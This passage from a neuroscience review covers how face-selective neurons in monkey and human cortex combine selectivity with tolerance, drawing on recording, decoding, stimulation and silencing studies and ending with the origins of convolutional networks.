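The rule can hold under the axis model, in which a face cell is selective along one direction and does not change its firing along any direction at right angles to it. An arbitrary series of shapes will rarely run exactly at right angles to a cell's axis, so a cell with large weights will usually change its firing more along such a series than a cell with small weights.

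### Why both properties can rise from V4 to IT

*Selectivity and Tolerance ("Invariance") Both Increase* (Rust and DiCarlo, 2010) compared populations of cells in V4 and IT. The two populations encoded natural images about equally well, but the IT population was much more sensitive to scrambling that preserved many of the images' statistics. This suggests that IT cells depend more on particular combinations of features. The IT population was also better at telling objects apart across changes in position, size and context. This greater tolerance could arise because IT cells have larger receptive fields and keep their preferences more consistently within them.

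Rust and DiCarlo (2012), in *Balanced Increases in Selectivity and Tolerance Produce Constant Sparseness along the Ventral Visual Stream*, found that sparseness was on average about the same in V4 and IT, even though one might expect cells to respond to fewer images as they become more selective along the pathway. The average cell in either area fired at more than half its peak rate to about 10% of natural images.

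These results are compatible because conjunction selectivity and sparseness are different properties. Suppose a V4 cell responds to a feature that 10% of images contain at a certain place. A later cell that also requires a second, independent and equally common feature there will respond to only 1% of images. If the later cell accepts the pair at any of ten places, and the places are independent, it will respond to 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%, of images. It requires a more specific combination of features than the V4 cell and tolerates more changes in position, but responds to almost the same share of images.

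The same arithmetic applies to differences between cells within one area. Rust and DiCarlo found that sparseness rose with conjunction selectivity and fell with tolerance in both V4 and IT. Zoccolan and colleagues used sparseness as their main measure of selectivity, so some of the trade-off they found between selectivity and tolerance may arise because a cell that responds to its features in more places responds to more images. It is less clear whether conjunction selectivity itself trades off against tolerance. Sharpee (2013) notes that some studies found an inverse relationship and others found no significant one.

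Sparseness may also stay level earlier in the pathway, between V1 and V4. Karantzas, Franke and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*, recorded from both areas and trained a network to predict each neuron's responses, then used it to estimate responses to 1.2 million images. The spread of sparseness was similar in the two areas, but the comparison includes only neurons that the network predicted well, which were 98% of those in V1 and 52% of those in V4.

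Many of the less sparse cells fired above their resting rate for one feature and below it for another. A fall in firing can be as specific as a rise, so a low S does not mean that a cell carries little information.

### Reading identity from imperfect cells

A single cell's sparseness across images also differs from the sparseness of a population's response to a single image. Lehky, Kiani and colleagues (2011) measured both in 674 IT cells shown 806 photographs. The population responses were sparser, mainly because some cells have a much wider range of firing rates than others. The properties of a population therefore cannot be inferred from those of its average cell.

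This is also true of tolerance. The two invented cells below both prefer object A to object B, but cell 1 responds most to objects on the left of the visual field and cell 2 to objects on the right.

| Stimulus | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 1 + cell 2 | Cell 1 − cell 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A on the left | 40 | 10 | 50 | 30 |
| A on the right | 10 | 40 | 50 | −30 |
| B on the left | 20 | 5 | 25 | 15 |
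| B on the right | 5 | 20 | 25 | −15 |

Neither cell's response alone identifies the object. Cell 1, for example, fires more to B on the left than to A on the right. But the sum of the two responses is 50 for A and 25 for B in both positions, so a later neuron with a threshold between these values would respond to A in either position and never to B. A second neuron could signal the object's position using the difference between the two responses, which is positive on the left and negative on the right.

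This works because both cells keep their preference for A. Suppose instead that cell 1 fires at 40 to either object on the left and at 10 to either on the right, while cell 2 fires at 40 to A on the left or B on the right and at 10 otherwise. The four stimuli still produce four different pairs of responses, so each pair still identifies the object. But whatever weights a later neuron gives the two cells, its weighted totals for A in the two positions add up to the same number as its totals for B. The neuron therefore cannot have both totals for A above its threshold and both totals for B below it.

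Li, Cox and colleagues (2009) tested this kind of readout on 68 IT neurons in *What Response Properties Do Individual Neurons Need*. Two monkeys looked at a fixed point while a star, a triangle and a cross appeared alone or together, at the centre of gaze or 2 degrees above or below it. Decoders applied a threshold to a weighted sum of the cells' spike counts to decide whether a given shape was present at any position.

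The decoders were right 69.1% of the time with single shapes and 68.9% when the test included scenes with two or three shapes. Guessing would give 50%. Yet a typical cell's response to its preferred shape fell by about 36% when the shape moved to the worst position, and by about the same amount when other shapes appeared. The decoders' accuracy rose to 73.6% when they had to decide whether a shape was present at a particular position.

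An accuracy of 69% is far from reliable, but it came from only 68 cells. Li and colleagues simulated a population ten times as large by copying the recorded cells and giving each copy its own random variation. With this larger population, accuracy reached about 80% for identity alone and 85% for identity at a given position.

### Preference order and constant firing

Li and colleagues simulated many populations of cells to find out which properties of single cells make a population useful, and tested them with the same kind of decoder. Once receptive fields were wide enough to leave no gaps, widening them further had little effect on how well the decoder identified objects regardless of position. But cells that responded equally at every position carried no information about where an object was.

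The results for clutter were similar. The researchers compared four kinds of cells. Three responded to several objects with the maximum, the sum or the average of their responses to the individual objects, and the fourth divided the sum by a measure of total activity. All four supported recognition about equally well, although only the maximum is unaffected by the objects that evoke weaker responses. Performance dropped substantially when a cell's response to several objects was not systematically related to its responses to the individual objects.

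Li and colleagues then built populations whose cells either kept or changed their order of preference among objects as an object moved or its neighbours changed. The populations that kept their order performed much better. The amount that the cells' firing varied with position or clutter predicted performance poorly. This helps explain how DiCarlo and Maunsell's monkeys could recognise shapes at positions where many IT cells had almost stopped responding. Those cells had mostly kept their order of preference.

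Preserved order does not solve every problem of clutter. Zoccolan and colleagues doubted that cells with limited clutter tolerance could support recognition in natural scenes, because objects can combine in virtually endless ways. They noted that when an animal knows which object to look for, attention brings cells' responses closer to their level without clutter. Li and colleagues showed that a readout can work without such help, but they showed this only for up to three simple shapes on a plain background.

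Cells in a population also need to differ from one another. In V4, natural texture and high contrast both increase the response at most recording sites, so the response at a single site cannot distinguish a faint texture from high-contrast noise. *Emergence of a contrast-invariant representation of naturalistic texture in macaque visual cortex* reports that a linear decoder could tell them apart using many sites, after the researchers removed the part of the population response that varied with contrast. Suppose texture adds 10 spikes per second at one site and 2 at another, while higher contrast adds 10 at both. Subtracting the second response from the first cancels the effect of contrast and leaves 8 spikes per second for texture. If texture also added 10 at both sites, the subtraction would cancel texture as well.

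Constant firing across positions may still have an advantage that these tests could not reveal, because Li and colleagues trained their decoders at every position they later tested. In the two-cell example, a downstream neuron trained on A and B only on the left could separate them by applying a threshold of 30 to cell 1 alone. It would then fail to respond to A on the right, where cell 1 fires at only 10. Input from a cell that responded equally on both sides would let the neuron respond to A on the right without further training.

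## Face areas and face cells in the human brain

Researchers can rarely record from single neurons in people as they do in monkeys, so they mostly use fMRI. Each fMRI measurement averages over a great many neurons in a cube of tissue 2 or 3 mm wide. A region could therefore respond more to faces because it contains many face cells among cells that prefer other things, or because most of its neurons respond to everything but somewhat more to faces. Similarly, if a region responds equally to a face on the left and on the right, each neuron may tolerate the change of position, or different neurons may respond at each position.

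Electrodes can distinguish between these possibilities, but only in a few patients. When drugs don't control a patient's epilepsy, surgeons sometimes implant electrodes for a week or so to find where the seizures begin. Fine wires at the tip can record the activity of single neurons. Surgeons choose the sites for medical reasons, so the wires may end at the edge of a face area or miss it.

### The fusiform face area

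Kanwisher, McDermott and Chun named the fusiform face area (FFA) in 1997, after scans showed that part of the fusiform gyrus, a ridge on the underside of the temporal lobe, responded more to faces than to objects. The FFA is one of a series of face areas, with the occipital face area (OFA) behind it and an anterior temporal face area (ATL) in front. Many researchers divide the FFA into a posterior part, FFA-1, and an anterior part, FFA-2. Local damage to the FFA can impair face recognition, and electrical stimulation there can change how faces look.

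Yovel and colleagues report that responses depend less on a face's position and more on its identity toward the front of this series. In 2004, Andrews and Ewbank tested the effects of size and viewpoint using adaptation, the drop in a region's response when the same stimulus is repeated. The response in the fusiform gyrus still dropped when the face changed in size, which suggests that the region responds similarly to a face at different sizes. The response recovered when the viewpoint changed.

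Other imaging studies found that left and right profiles evoked similar patterns of activity in the FFA but not in the OFA, much as AL cells in monkeys respond alike to mirror-image views. But Revsine's objection about brightness and contrast also applies to these studies, so their results are weak evidence that the FFA contains mirror-symmetric cells.

### Single neurons in human face areas

The few recordings from human face areas show that these areas contain face cells. *Face neurons in human visual cortex* reports that most visually responsive neurons in the OFA strongly preferred faces to objects and responded early, although scrambled faces and face-like objects could also activate them. Axelrod, Rozier and colleagues (2019) described similar cells near the FFA in *Face-selective neurons in the vicinity of the human fusiform face area*. These cells responded strongly within 150 milliseconds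 to any person's face, according to Axelrod in Medical Xpress' *Researchers identify neurons in the human visual cortex that respond to faces* (2019). Most such reports describe a single patient, though the review *Intracerebral Electrophysiological Recordings to Understand the Neural Basis of Human Face Recognition* mentions one study with eight.

Quian Quiroga, Boscaglia and colleagues (2023), in *Single neuron responses underlying face recognition in the human midfusiform face-selective cortex*, recorded from five patients while they looked at 60 pictures of famous and unknown faces and places. They obtained 78 signals, 33 from single neurons and 45 that mixed the spikes of several neighbouring neurons. Of these, 19 responded only to faces, 7 only to places and 17 to both, so 36 of the 78 (46%) responded to faces.

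This is far below the 90% or more usual in monkey face patches, but the monkey figure includes only visually responsive cells. Among the 43 responsive signals in the patients, 84% responded to faces. The human criterion was also more lenient. It compared firing during faces with firing just before or as the picture appeared, so it would include a cell that responded equally to everything. Some wires also ended away from the peak of face-selective activity. The species may really differ too, since macaques have no fusiform gyrus.

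Responses to faces were on average no stronger than responses to places. The region's larger fMRI response to faces therefore probably comes from more neurons responding to faces, not from broadly tuned neurons responding to them more strongly.

A decoder using all the responsive signals distinguished pictures of faces from pictures of places 91% of the time. Using only the signals that responded to faces, it distinguished famous faces from unknown ones 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. It also identified the exact picture from all 60 in 22% of trials, compared with less than 2% by chance. However, the patients never saw the same face from different views, so the decoder may have identified the picture rather than the person.

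### Cells that respond to one person

The best-known human recordings come from the medial temporal lobe, which is outside visual cortex. This region includes the amygdala, the entorhinal and parahippocampal cortex, and the hippocampus, which is essential for forming memories. In *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005) found cells in this region that responded to very different pictures of one particular person.

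They recorded from eight patients in 21 sessions. In the morning they showed each patient about 94 pictures of famous people, landmarks, animals and objects to find any that made a cell respond. Soon afterwards they showed three to eight different pictures of each person or thing that had triggered a response. Each picture appeared six times for one second. They counted a response if the median number of spikes between 300 and 1,000 milliseconds after a picture appeared was at least two and was more than five standard deviations above the average before the pictures appeared.

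Of 993 recorded signals, 343 came from single neurons. Of all 993, 132 responded to at least one picture, and on average each of those responded to only 2.8% of the pictures. One cell in the hippocampus fired in response to all seven photographs that showed the actress Jennifer Aniston by herself, and hardly responded to anything else, including pictures of her with Brad Pitt.

The experimenters used a score called the area under the ROC curve to test whether a cell preferred one person across different pictures. The score is the chance that a random picture of the person evokes more spikes than a random picture of anything else, counting ties as half. Suppose two pictures of the person evoke 6 and 3 spikes and three other pictures evoke 4, 1 and 0. These make six pairs, and the person's picture evokes more spikes in five of them, so the score is 5/6, or 0.83. A cell with no preference scores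 about 0.5.

The experimenters called a signal invariant if its score was higher than the scores for 99 randomly chosen sets of pictures. By this rule, 51 of the 132 signals were invariant, 38 of them to a particular person, and the median score was 0.94. The rule requires a cell to respond more strongly to one person's pictures than to other pictures, but not equally to all of that person's pictures, so it is looser than the earlier definition of invariance.

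Eight of the 132 also responded to the written name of a person or object and to no other name. One cell responded to photographs and a drawing of the actress Halle Berry, pictures of her dressed as Catwoman, and the words "Halle Berry", but not to other people dressed as Catwoman.

In 2005, Quian Quiroga and colleagues rejected the idea that the brain has one cell for each person, partly because some of the signals they recorded responded to two people. They also pointed out that if each cell responded to only one of the thousands of things a patient knows, the hundred or so pictures shown would be very unlikely to include it. Each cell probably responds to several things, most of which the experimenters never showed.

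### Why these cells belong to memory

A written name looks nothing like a face, so tolerance to size, position or viewpoint cannot explain why a cell responds to both. The patient must have learned that the name and the face belong together. Another cell's response also depended on what the patient believed. It responded to both the Sydney Opera House and the Baha'i Temple, which the patient had mistaken for the Opera House.

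People who have lost parts of the medial temporal lobe on both sides generally still perceive images normally, so visual recognition can hardly depend on these cells as its last stage.

The responses also start later, about 300 milliseconds after a picture appears, compared with about 150 in the fusiform gyrus. In their 2023 comparison, Quian Quiroga and colleagues suggested that the brain may use the extra time to work out what the picture means to the viewer. They noted that hippocampal cells respond to only about 1.7% of pictures, mainly those of familiar things, whereas the fusiform cells they recorded responded to 15% and showed no overall preference for familiar ones.

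Rey, Gori and colleagues argue in *Single Neuron Coding of Identity* that cells in the medial temporal lobe tend to lose sensory detail, which suits them to memory. They say a full memory of someone combines these cells with cells elsewhere in the cortex that keep the detail. The person-selective cells are therefore a poor model for the end of the ventral pathway, where AM cells still carry information about which way a head is turned.

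### Regions of face space

Cao, Wang and colleagues argue in *Feature-based encoding of face identity by single neurons* (2025) that many cells in the amygdala and hippocampus respond to how faces look rather than to who the people are. In their main experiment, 12 patients saw 500 photographs of 50 celebrities. The researchers used a network trained to recognise faces to place the photographs on a two-dimensional map, with similar-looking faces close together.

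Of 1,577 cells, 155 responded selectively to particular celebrities, and 102 of these responded to more than one. For 42 of those 102, all the celebrities the cell responded to lay in a single region of the map. These regions covered about 2% to 10% of the map.

In *Computational single-neuron mechanisms of visual object coding in the human temporal lobe*, Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found an axis code for objects in human visual cortex and region-like tuning in the medial temporal lobe. They recorded the axis code with electrodes that sum the activity of many neurons, so it does not show that single human cells have axes. An axis cell's response keeps rising along its preferred axis, whereas a region cell fires to faces inside its region and less to those beyond it. Cao and colleagues propose that region cells combine signals from axis cells in visual cortex, and the AND-like tuning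 described earlier is one way they could do so.

The map can exaggerate the evidence for regions. In the network's later layers, photographs of one person cluster, so even a cell that responded only to identity would appear to have a region. Cao and colleagues therefore also used earlier layers, in which photographs of one person are scattered, and still found cells with regions. They also showed patients strangers' faces. Twenty-six cells had regions that contained some of these faces, and they responded only slightly more strongly to the faces inside their regions than to those outside.

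Looks and associations are hard to separate because patients tended to rate celebrities who seemed related as looking alike too. Of 62 cells in one analysis, 16 followed only looks, 6 only associations, 21 both and 19 neither. Cells that followed looks responded after 264 milliseconds on average, and those that followed associations after 387. The researchers see cells that respond to a region of facial features as a step between visual features and the memory of a person. That is more plausible than the idea that regions completely replace the older account, since a region of facial features cannot explain why a cell responds to a written name.

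### Does context change the response?

If these cells represent a person in memory, they might respond differently depending on what the patient is remembering about that person. Hippocampal cells in rats and monkeys often change their responses with the setting or the task. To test this, Rey, Panagiotaropoulos and colleagues (2025) had nine patients learn four short stories, two about each of two people (*Lack of context modulation in human single neuron responses*). In some sessions, the stories shared a place instead of a person.

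Of 737 signals, 33 responded more to one of the two people or places, and only one of those differed between the two stories. When patients later retold the stories without seeing the pictures, 16 of the 22 signals still available differed between the two people or places, and none differed between the stories. The firing often rose before the patient spoke the name. A decoder using all the signals in a session identified the person or place 84% of the time while patients were learning the stories, but could not identify the story.

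Bausch, Niediek and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct neuronal populations in the human brain combine content and context*, found somewhat more influence of context. Sixteen patients compared two pictures to answer a question, such as which showed something bigger or which they liked better. Of 3,109 neurons, 597 responded differently to different pictures, and 73 of these (12%) also changed their firing with the question. The share was 21% in the hippocampus. One cell responded only to a picture of a hamburger, but did so more strongly when the question was which item the patient had last seen in real life. Only 50 neurons responded to specific combinations of picture and question.

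The two results differ less than they seem to, because if 12% of cells change with context, a sample of 33 would contain one or none about 8% of the time. A question that changes what the patient must do with a picture may also affect cells more than a story that only provides context for it. Both experiments suggest that most of these cells respond to their preferred person or thing regardless of context. Bausch and colleagues also found 127 neurons whose activity changed with the question but not with the picture, so the brain may store an event through the joint activity of separate cells for its content and its context.

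### Matching monkey patches to human areas

To apply the findings from monkey face patches to people, researchers need to know which human area corresponds to which patch. Different kinds of evidence have suggested different matches.

| Evidence | Human match for ML | Human match for AL |
|---|---|---|
| Mirror-symmetric responses in human imaging | OFA | FFA |
| Layout of the surrounding cortex, in one analysis | FFA-1 | FFA-2 |
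| Warping a map of the whole macaque cortex onto the human cortex | FFA | ATL |

Vinken, Sharma and Livingstone (2025), in *Mapping macaque to human cortex with natural scene responses*, compared the areas without first deciding which property mattered. They showed monkeys 700 photographs of people, animals, food, sports and other everyday scenes, and recorded from 48 sites at the location of ML and 116 in the region of AL. They correlated these responses with fMRI responses to the same photographs in seven people, correcting for noise in both datasets.

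The ML sites matched the FFA better than the OFA, and matched the ATL no better than the FFA. The AL sites matched the ATL best. These results support the pairing found by whole-cortex warping and are clear evidence against pairing ML with the OFA. The evidence against pairing ML with FFA-1 and AL with FFA-2 is weaker, because the test for that pattern narrowly missed significance (p = 0.057). Each monkey also had recordings from only one area, so differences between animals could be mistaken for differences between areas.

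If ML corresponds to the FFA, the imaging reports of mirror symmetry in the FFA are puzzling, since most ML cells lack it. Vinken and colleagues suspect that the reports reflect simple image properties. Alternatively, the two areas may respond alike to scenes but differently to changes in head orientation. The comparison could not test this well because only 26 of the 700 photographs prominently showed a face. It also did not include AM, the patch with the greatest tolerance to viewpoint, whose human counterpart remains uncertain.

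## What happens when face cells are stimulated or silenced

Recordings show when a cell fires, but not whether anything later in the brain depends on that firing. Yovel and colleagues describe experiments in which magnetic pulses through the skull disrupted the right OFA. People became worse at telling face shapes apart, but not at telling objects or bodies apart, even though the OFA also responds substantially to both. A region's response to a category therefore doesn't show that people need the region to recognise that category.

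If stimulating face cells changes behaviour, then later stages of processing can use their signals. If silencing the cells impairs behaviour, then normal performance depends at least partly on them.

### Stimulation biases judgements towards faces

In *Microstimulation of inferotemporal cortex influences face categorization*, Afraz, Kiani and Esteky (2006) trained two macaques to judge whether a noisy picture showed a face. The picture appeared for 54 milliseconds, and the monkey answered by looking at one of two targets. Some pictures were pure noise, and for these the monkey got juice at random half the time.

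The experimenters first measured how well small clusters of neurons in IT distinguished faces from other images. They called a site face-selective if its d′ exceeded 1, a much stricter threshold than the 0.2 Shi and colleagues used for single cells. They then stimulated 31 face-selective sites and 55 others with weak current pulses for 50 milliseconds.

To measure the effect, they fitted a curve to the monkey's choices:

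P(face) = 1 / (1 + e^−(α + βx + λ))

Here x is the strength of the picture, from −100 for a clear non-face through 0 for pure noise to 100 for a clear face. The constants α and β describe the monkey's choices without stimulation, and λ is the effect of stimulation, which is zero on trials without it. The ratio λ/β is the change in x that would have the same effect as stimulation. If α were 0, β 0.05 and λ 0.5, stimulation would raise the share of "face" answers to pure noise from 50% to 62%, as would raising x from 0 to 10.

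Stimulation significantly increased "face" choices at 19 of the 31 face-selective sites, but at only one of the other 55. That site had a d′ of 0.94, just below the cut-off for face selectivity. Stimulation did not significantly reduce "face" choices at any site. The effect was larger where the cells were more face-selective and where neighbouring sites also preferred faces.

The timing makes it unlikely that the monkeys were just reacting to the current. When stimulation came 50 to 100 milliseconds after the picture appeared, the size of the shift correlated with the site's selectivity (r = 0.64). There was no such correlation when it came in the first 50 milliseconds, before visual signals normally reach IT. The monkeys also received less juice when the shifts in the two later periods were larger, so the bias was not a strategy for earning rewards.

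This is good evidence that activity in face-selective clusters can influence a decision about whether a face is present. It does not show that the monkeys needed those clusters to make the decision, because later stages of processing might respond to artificial activity in the clusters even if they don't normally depend on it.

### Silencing impairs face detection

*A causal relationship between face-patch activity and face-detection behavior* (Sadagopan, Zarco and Freiwald, 2017) tested whether monkeys need ML to find faces. Two macaques used touchscreens in their home cages. Each screen showed 24 objects on a cluttered background, and the monkey had to touch the one object that was a human face, a monkey body or a shoe. The researchers varied how visible the objects were, and changed the size, position and tilt of the faces so that the monkeys could not rely on a fixed pattern.

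The researchers injected muscimol, a drug that temporarily silences neurons, into ML on one side of the brain. They mixed in a tracer that shows up in scans to check where the drug had gone. On average, the drug covered 44% of the patch.

Across 11 sessions, face detection fell by about 11%. The monkeys needed clearer pictures to find half the faces, with the required visibility rising from 0.37 to 0.45. Performance on bodies and shoes did not fall significantly, and injections outside ML had no significant effect. Face detection returned to normal after the drug wore off.

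The true contribution of ML could be larger, since the other hemisphere was intact and the monkeys could move their eyes to use it. The deficit also shrank by about one percentage point with each session, perhaps because the monkeys learned to compensate. But the experimenters did not track eye movements, and *Inactivation of face-selective neurons alters eye movements when free viewing faces* reports that silencing the middle face patch changes how monkeys look at faces. The monkeys might therefore have had some of their difficulty finding a face because they looked in different places.

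### Silencing also impairs judgements of face gender

In *Optogenetic and pharmacological suppression of spatial clusters of face neurons*, Afraz, Boyden and DiCarlo (2015) tested whether clusters of face cells are also needed to tell faces apart. Two macaques judged whether computer-generated faces were male or female. Each face appeared for a tenth of a second, slightly to the left or right of the centre of gaze.

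The experimenters used a virus to make neurons produce a protein that suppresses their activity when light hits it. On half the trials, an optical fibre delivered a 200-millisecond laser pulse to a region about a millimetre across. At the median site, the light reduced the number of spikes evoked by a picture by a third.

Shining light on 17 face-selective sites reduced accuracy by an average of 2 percentage points for faces on the opposite side of the visual field, the side each half of IT mainly responds to. It had no significant effect for faces on the same side. Suppressing activity just as strongly at 23 less selective sites had no significant effect for faces on either side. Light had no effect before the virus injection, so tissue heating did not cause the drop in accuracy.

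The experimenters also injected muscimol, which silenced a region about 3 millimetres across. Accuracy for faces on the side opposite the injection fell about 5.5 percentage points below accuracy for faces on the same side.

These effects are small but not negligible. The monkeys normally answered 85–95% of trials correctly, and guessing would give 50%, so losing the ability completely would lower their accuracy by about 40 percentage points. The light caused roughly a twentieth of that drop and the drug about a seventh, although each affected only part of IT. These monkeys did no other task, so we cannot tell from their results whether the same cells also help to distinguish objects other than faces.

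Silencing could have impaired gender judgements in two ways. If face detection acts as a gate for detailed analysis, as Tsao and Livingstone had proposed, silencing the detectors would impair every later judgement about the face. Or the silenced cells might themselves carry the information about gender.

To compare these explanations, Afraz, Boyden and DiCarlo measured how well a weighted sum of responses from each of 16 small regions could separate male from female faces. Silencing did more harm in regions where this readout worked better (r = −0.60), but also in regions where cells were more face-selective (r = −0.57). The two properties tended to occur in the same regions, so the experiment could not rule out a gate. At individual recording sites the two properties were only weakly related, so silencing particular cells rather than whole regions might distinguish the explanations.

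The switch that Shi and colleagues found suggests another test. If face cells first use a code for detection and then one for discrimination, silencing them only before 100 milliseconds should mainly impair detection, and silencing them only afterwards should mainly impair discrimination. A 200-millisecond pulse is too long to test this. Silencing the early activity might also prevent the later code from developing, which could impair discrimination too.

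### Stimulation can change how some objects look

Moeller, Crapse and colleagues (2017), in *The effect of face patch microstimulation on perception of faces and objects*, asked whether face patches affect only the perception of faces. A monkey saw two images in turn, then looked in one of two directions to report whether they were the same. When the experimenters stimulated a face patch during the second of two identical faces, the monkey almost always reported that the faces differed, according to Caltech's *Altered perceptions*. The paper's *Reporting Checklist for Nature Neuroscience* lists changes in performance of up to 90 percentage points.

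The axis model offers a simple explanation. If a later stage recovers a face's features from weighted sums of cells' responses, the extra spikes from stimulation would change those sums, so the same picture would appear to have different features. This could also explain why the effect on faces depended on placing the electrode near the centre of a patch, where face cells are most concentrated.

Many objects looked unchanged during stimulation. The exceptions included apples, whose round outline is compatible with a face, and cartoon houses, which look somewhat like faces. Cartoon faces and two-tone images of faces were also affected. Since many objects were unaffected, the monkeys were probably not answering "different" just because they could feel the current.

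Stimulation changed the perception of some objects that did not normally activate the stimulated patch at all. This is hard to explain if the current only disturbed an existing response. But stimulating one patch can activate others, and the most posterior face patch responded to a wider range of images, including these objects. The current might therefore have changed perception through that patch.

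Two further studies suggest that the effects of an intervention spread in this way. *Bidirectional and parallel relationships in macaque face circuit* reports that monkey face patches influence each other in both directions, based on silencing some and scanning the rest. *Bidirectional and Cross-Hemispheric Modulations of Face-Selective Neural Activity Induced by Electrical Stimulation* finds that stimulating one face-selective region in a human patient reduced face selectivity in distant ones, even in the other hemisphere.

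The results on apples therefore suggest that activity in face patches can affect the perception of objects other than faces, but they do not show that monkeys normally need face cells to see apples. Sadagopan and colleagues found that silencing ML left the detection of bodies and shoes largely intact, but they did not try apples or other round objects, which would better test whether monkeys need face cells to see them.

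### Distorted faces and lost recognition in people

Brain damage provided the first evidence that people need particular regions to recognise faces. Yovel and colleagues describe Faith, who had surgery at 47 to remove a tumour from her right temporal lobe. When a childhood friend visited, Faith could see the friend's long eyelashes and straight teeth but could not take in the whole face, and recognised her only when she heard her voice. Her condition, acquired prosopagnosia, usually follows damage to face-selective areas towards the back of the right hemisphere.

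Two other patients make it unlikely that people have difficulty with faces only because faces are harder to recognise than other things. R.M. could not recognise his own face in a mirror, yet he outperformed every control participant at naming the make, model and year of cars in 210 photographs. C.K., by contrast, struggled to recognise a chair or a car but recognised upright faces normally. Face and object recognition must therefore depend at least partly on different mechanisms. However, natural brain damage is rarely confined to one area, so we can learn little about particular cells from these cases.

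Electrical stimulation is more precise and its effects are temporary. In 2012, Parvizi and colleagues stimulated face-selective parts of a patient's right fusiform gyrus while he looked at his doctor. Popular Science's *Electric Brain Stimulation Warps Your Perception Of Faces* reports that the doctor's face appeared to change immediately and returned to normal when the current stopped. The patient noticed only subtle changes in objects. In a later study, stimulating face areas in the right hemisphere distorted faces, but comparable stimulation on the left produced only simpler effects, such as flashes of light.

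Stimulating a face-selective site does not always have this effect. *Fast temporal dynamics and causal relevance of face processing* describes stimulation at 52 fusiform sites, 24 of them face-selective. Patients reported distorted faces only when researchers stimulated some of the face-selective sites, and never during sham stimulation, which delivered no current. The researchers call this part of their work anecdotal because they did it at the bedside with limited time and equipment.

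Stimulation can also make a person see a face that is not there. *Model-guided microstimulation steers primate visual behavior* (Mehrer, Lonnqvist and colleagues, 2025) recounts the case of a 26-year-old man with epilepsy who saw faces on top of whatever object he was looking at when current was applied over a face-selective region. The case was first described by Schalk and colleagues, who called these illusions "facephenes". This is only one patient's report, but it suggests that the monkeys in the 2006 experiment might also have seen something more like a face, rather than just choosing the "face" target more often.

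### Choosing where to stimulate with a network

Mehrer and colleagues used an artificial network to predict which stimulation sites in monkey IT would change behaviour most. Its units lie on a simulated sheet of cortex, and its training encouraged neighbouring units to respond alike. The researchers showed 4,000 images to the network and to two monkeys with electrode grids in IT. They then paired each electrode with a place in the network by moving a simulated grid across the sheet until its responses best matched those of the real grid.

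To simulate stimulation, they changed the activity of each unit according to its distance d from the electrode:

Δr(d) = min(r_base + γf, r_max) × e^(−d/λ)

The first factor is the effect at the electrode. It starts from a baseline rate r_base and increases with the pulse frequency f, up to a maximum r_max, set at 200 spikes per second. The constant γ determines how much each increase in frequency adds. The distance λ grows with the current, so a stronger current affects a wider area. If λ were half a millimetre, an effect of 200 spikes per second at the electrode would fall to 74 half a millimetre away and 27 at one millimetre.

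For each site, the researchers generated a series of seven images designed to activate its cells more and more strongly. The monkey saw one image and then chose whether it looked more like the first or the last image in the series. The network performed the same task with and without simulated current. The researchers tested the most promising combinations of site and images in the monkeys.

In the first experiment, sites with larger predicted effects tended to have larger actual effects (r = 0.53 across both monkeys), but on average, stimulation did not significantly shift the monkeys' choices in the intended direction. The second experiment was possible in only one monkey because the other's implants were failing. It produced a significant average shift (p = 0.043), but predicted and actual effects were barely correlated across sites (r = 0.09).

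The approach is promising, but neither experiment achieved both goals. The researchers also did not compare their chosen sites with randomly chosen ones, so it is unclear how much the network helped. The monkey experiments did not specifically target face cells, and the researchers stimulated face-selective sites only in the network. When they converted the resulting activity into pictures, a bear's face grew larger and a cat's tail turned into a second face.

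### Tolerance has not been tested on its own

The experiments in monkeys show that regions rich in face-selective cells help monkeys detect faces and tell them apart. None of these experiments removed the cells' tolerance while leaving their selectivity intact. Sadagopan and colleagues varied the size and tilt of faces, so the task required some tolerance, but silencing ML removed everything its cells contributed.

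Researchers could test selectivity and invariance separately by having monkeys match faces shown from the same view or from different views. The invented scores below illustrate how losing each property might affect performance.

| | Same view | Different views |
|---|---|---|
| Before the intervention | 90% | 80% |
| Loss of selectivity between faces | 70% | 65% |
| Loss of tolerance to viewpoint | 90% | 65% |

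Even the last row would need careful interpretation, because matching across views is harder than matching within a view, and a mild general impairment might lower performance only on the harder task. Before the intervention, experimenters could guard against this by adding noise to the same-view pictures until both tasks were equally difficult.

Afraz, Boyden and DiCarlo note that removing or cooling large parts of IT has typically reduced performance by only 10–15%. The drop may also have been small because the tasks did not require tolerance.

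Recent studies in people have not shown whether stimulating face-processing regions affects the ability to recognise a face across views. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of High-Definition Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation*, passed a weak current through the scalp over these regions and tested how well people could tell different views of a face apart. The effect of stimulation over the left FFA depended on how well each person had performed beforehand. But the task measured how well people notice that a head has turned, which is almost the opposite of recognising a person despite the turn. A 2026 review, *Effects of transcranial electrical stimulation on face identification and related perceptual processes*, covers 28 studies of scalp stimulation, but their results are hard to combine because the tasks range from remembering faces to judging their orientation.

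The swap experiments by Li and DiCarlo are still the closest approach to removing tolerance alone in single cells. They reduced IT cells' selectivity at one image size but not at another, though the experimenters did not test whether the monkeys then confused the objects at the altered size. Repeating the procedure in a face patch and testing the same animals' recognition at both sizes would connect the change in tolerance to behaviour, although viewing the swapped images might also change cells elsewhere in the brain.

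## How artificial networks become tolerant, and to what

Experimenters cannot yet remove a face cell's tolerance without affecting its selectivity, partly because they do not know which connections produce the tolerance. In an artificial network they know every connection, so they can work out which parts of the design make units tolerant, change those parts, and search for image changes that leave the network's responses the same.

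### From simple and complex cells to convolutional networks

The design of convolutional networks goes back to recordings that David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel made from V1 in cats around 1960. They found two main kinds of cell. A simple cell responds to a bar or edge with a particular orientation in a particular place. A complex cell also prefers one orientation, but it responds wherever the bar falls within a small region. Hubel and Wiesel proposed that each complex cell receives signals from several simple cells that prefer the same orientation at neighbouring positions. The complex cell would then get its selectivity for orientation from the simple cells and its tolerance to position from combining their signals.

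In 1980, Kunihiko Fukushima built a network on this principle, the Neocognitron. It alternates layers of S-cells with layers of C-cells. Each S-cell detects a small pattern in one place, and all the S-cells that detect the same pattern share the same weights. Each C-cell responds if any of several neighbouring S-cells has detected its pattern. The next layer of S-cells detects combinations of C-cell responses, so the patterns become more complex and the range of acceptable positions grows from layer to layer.

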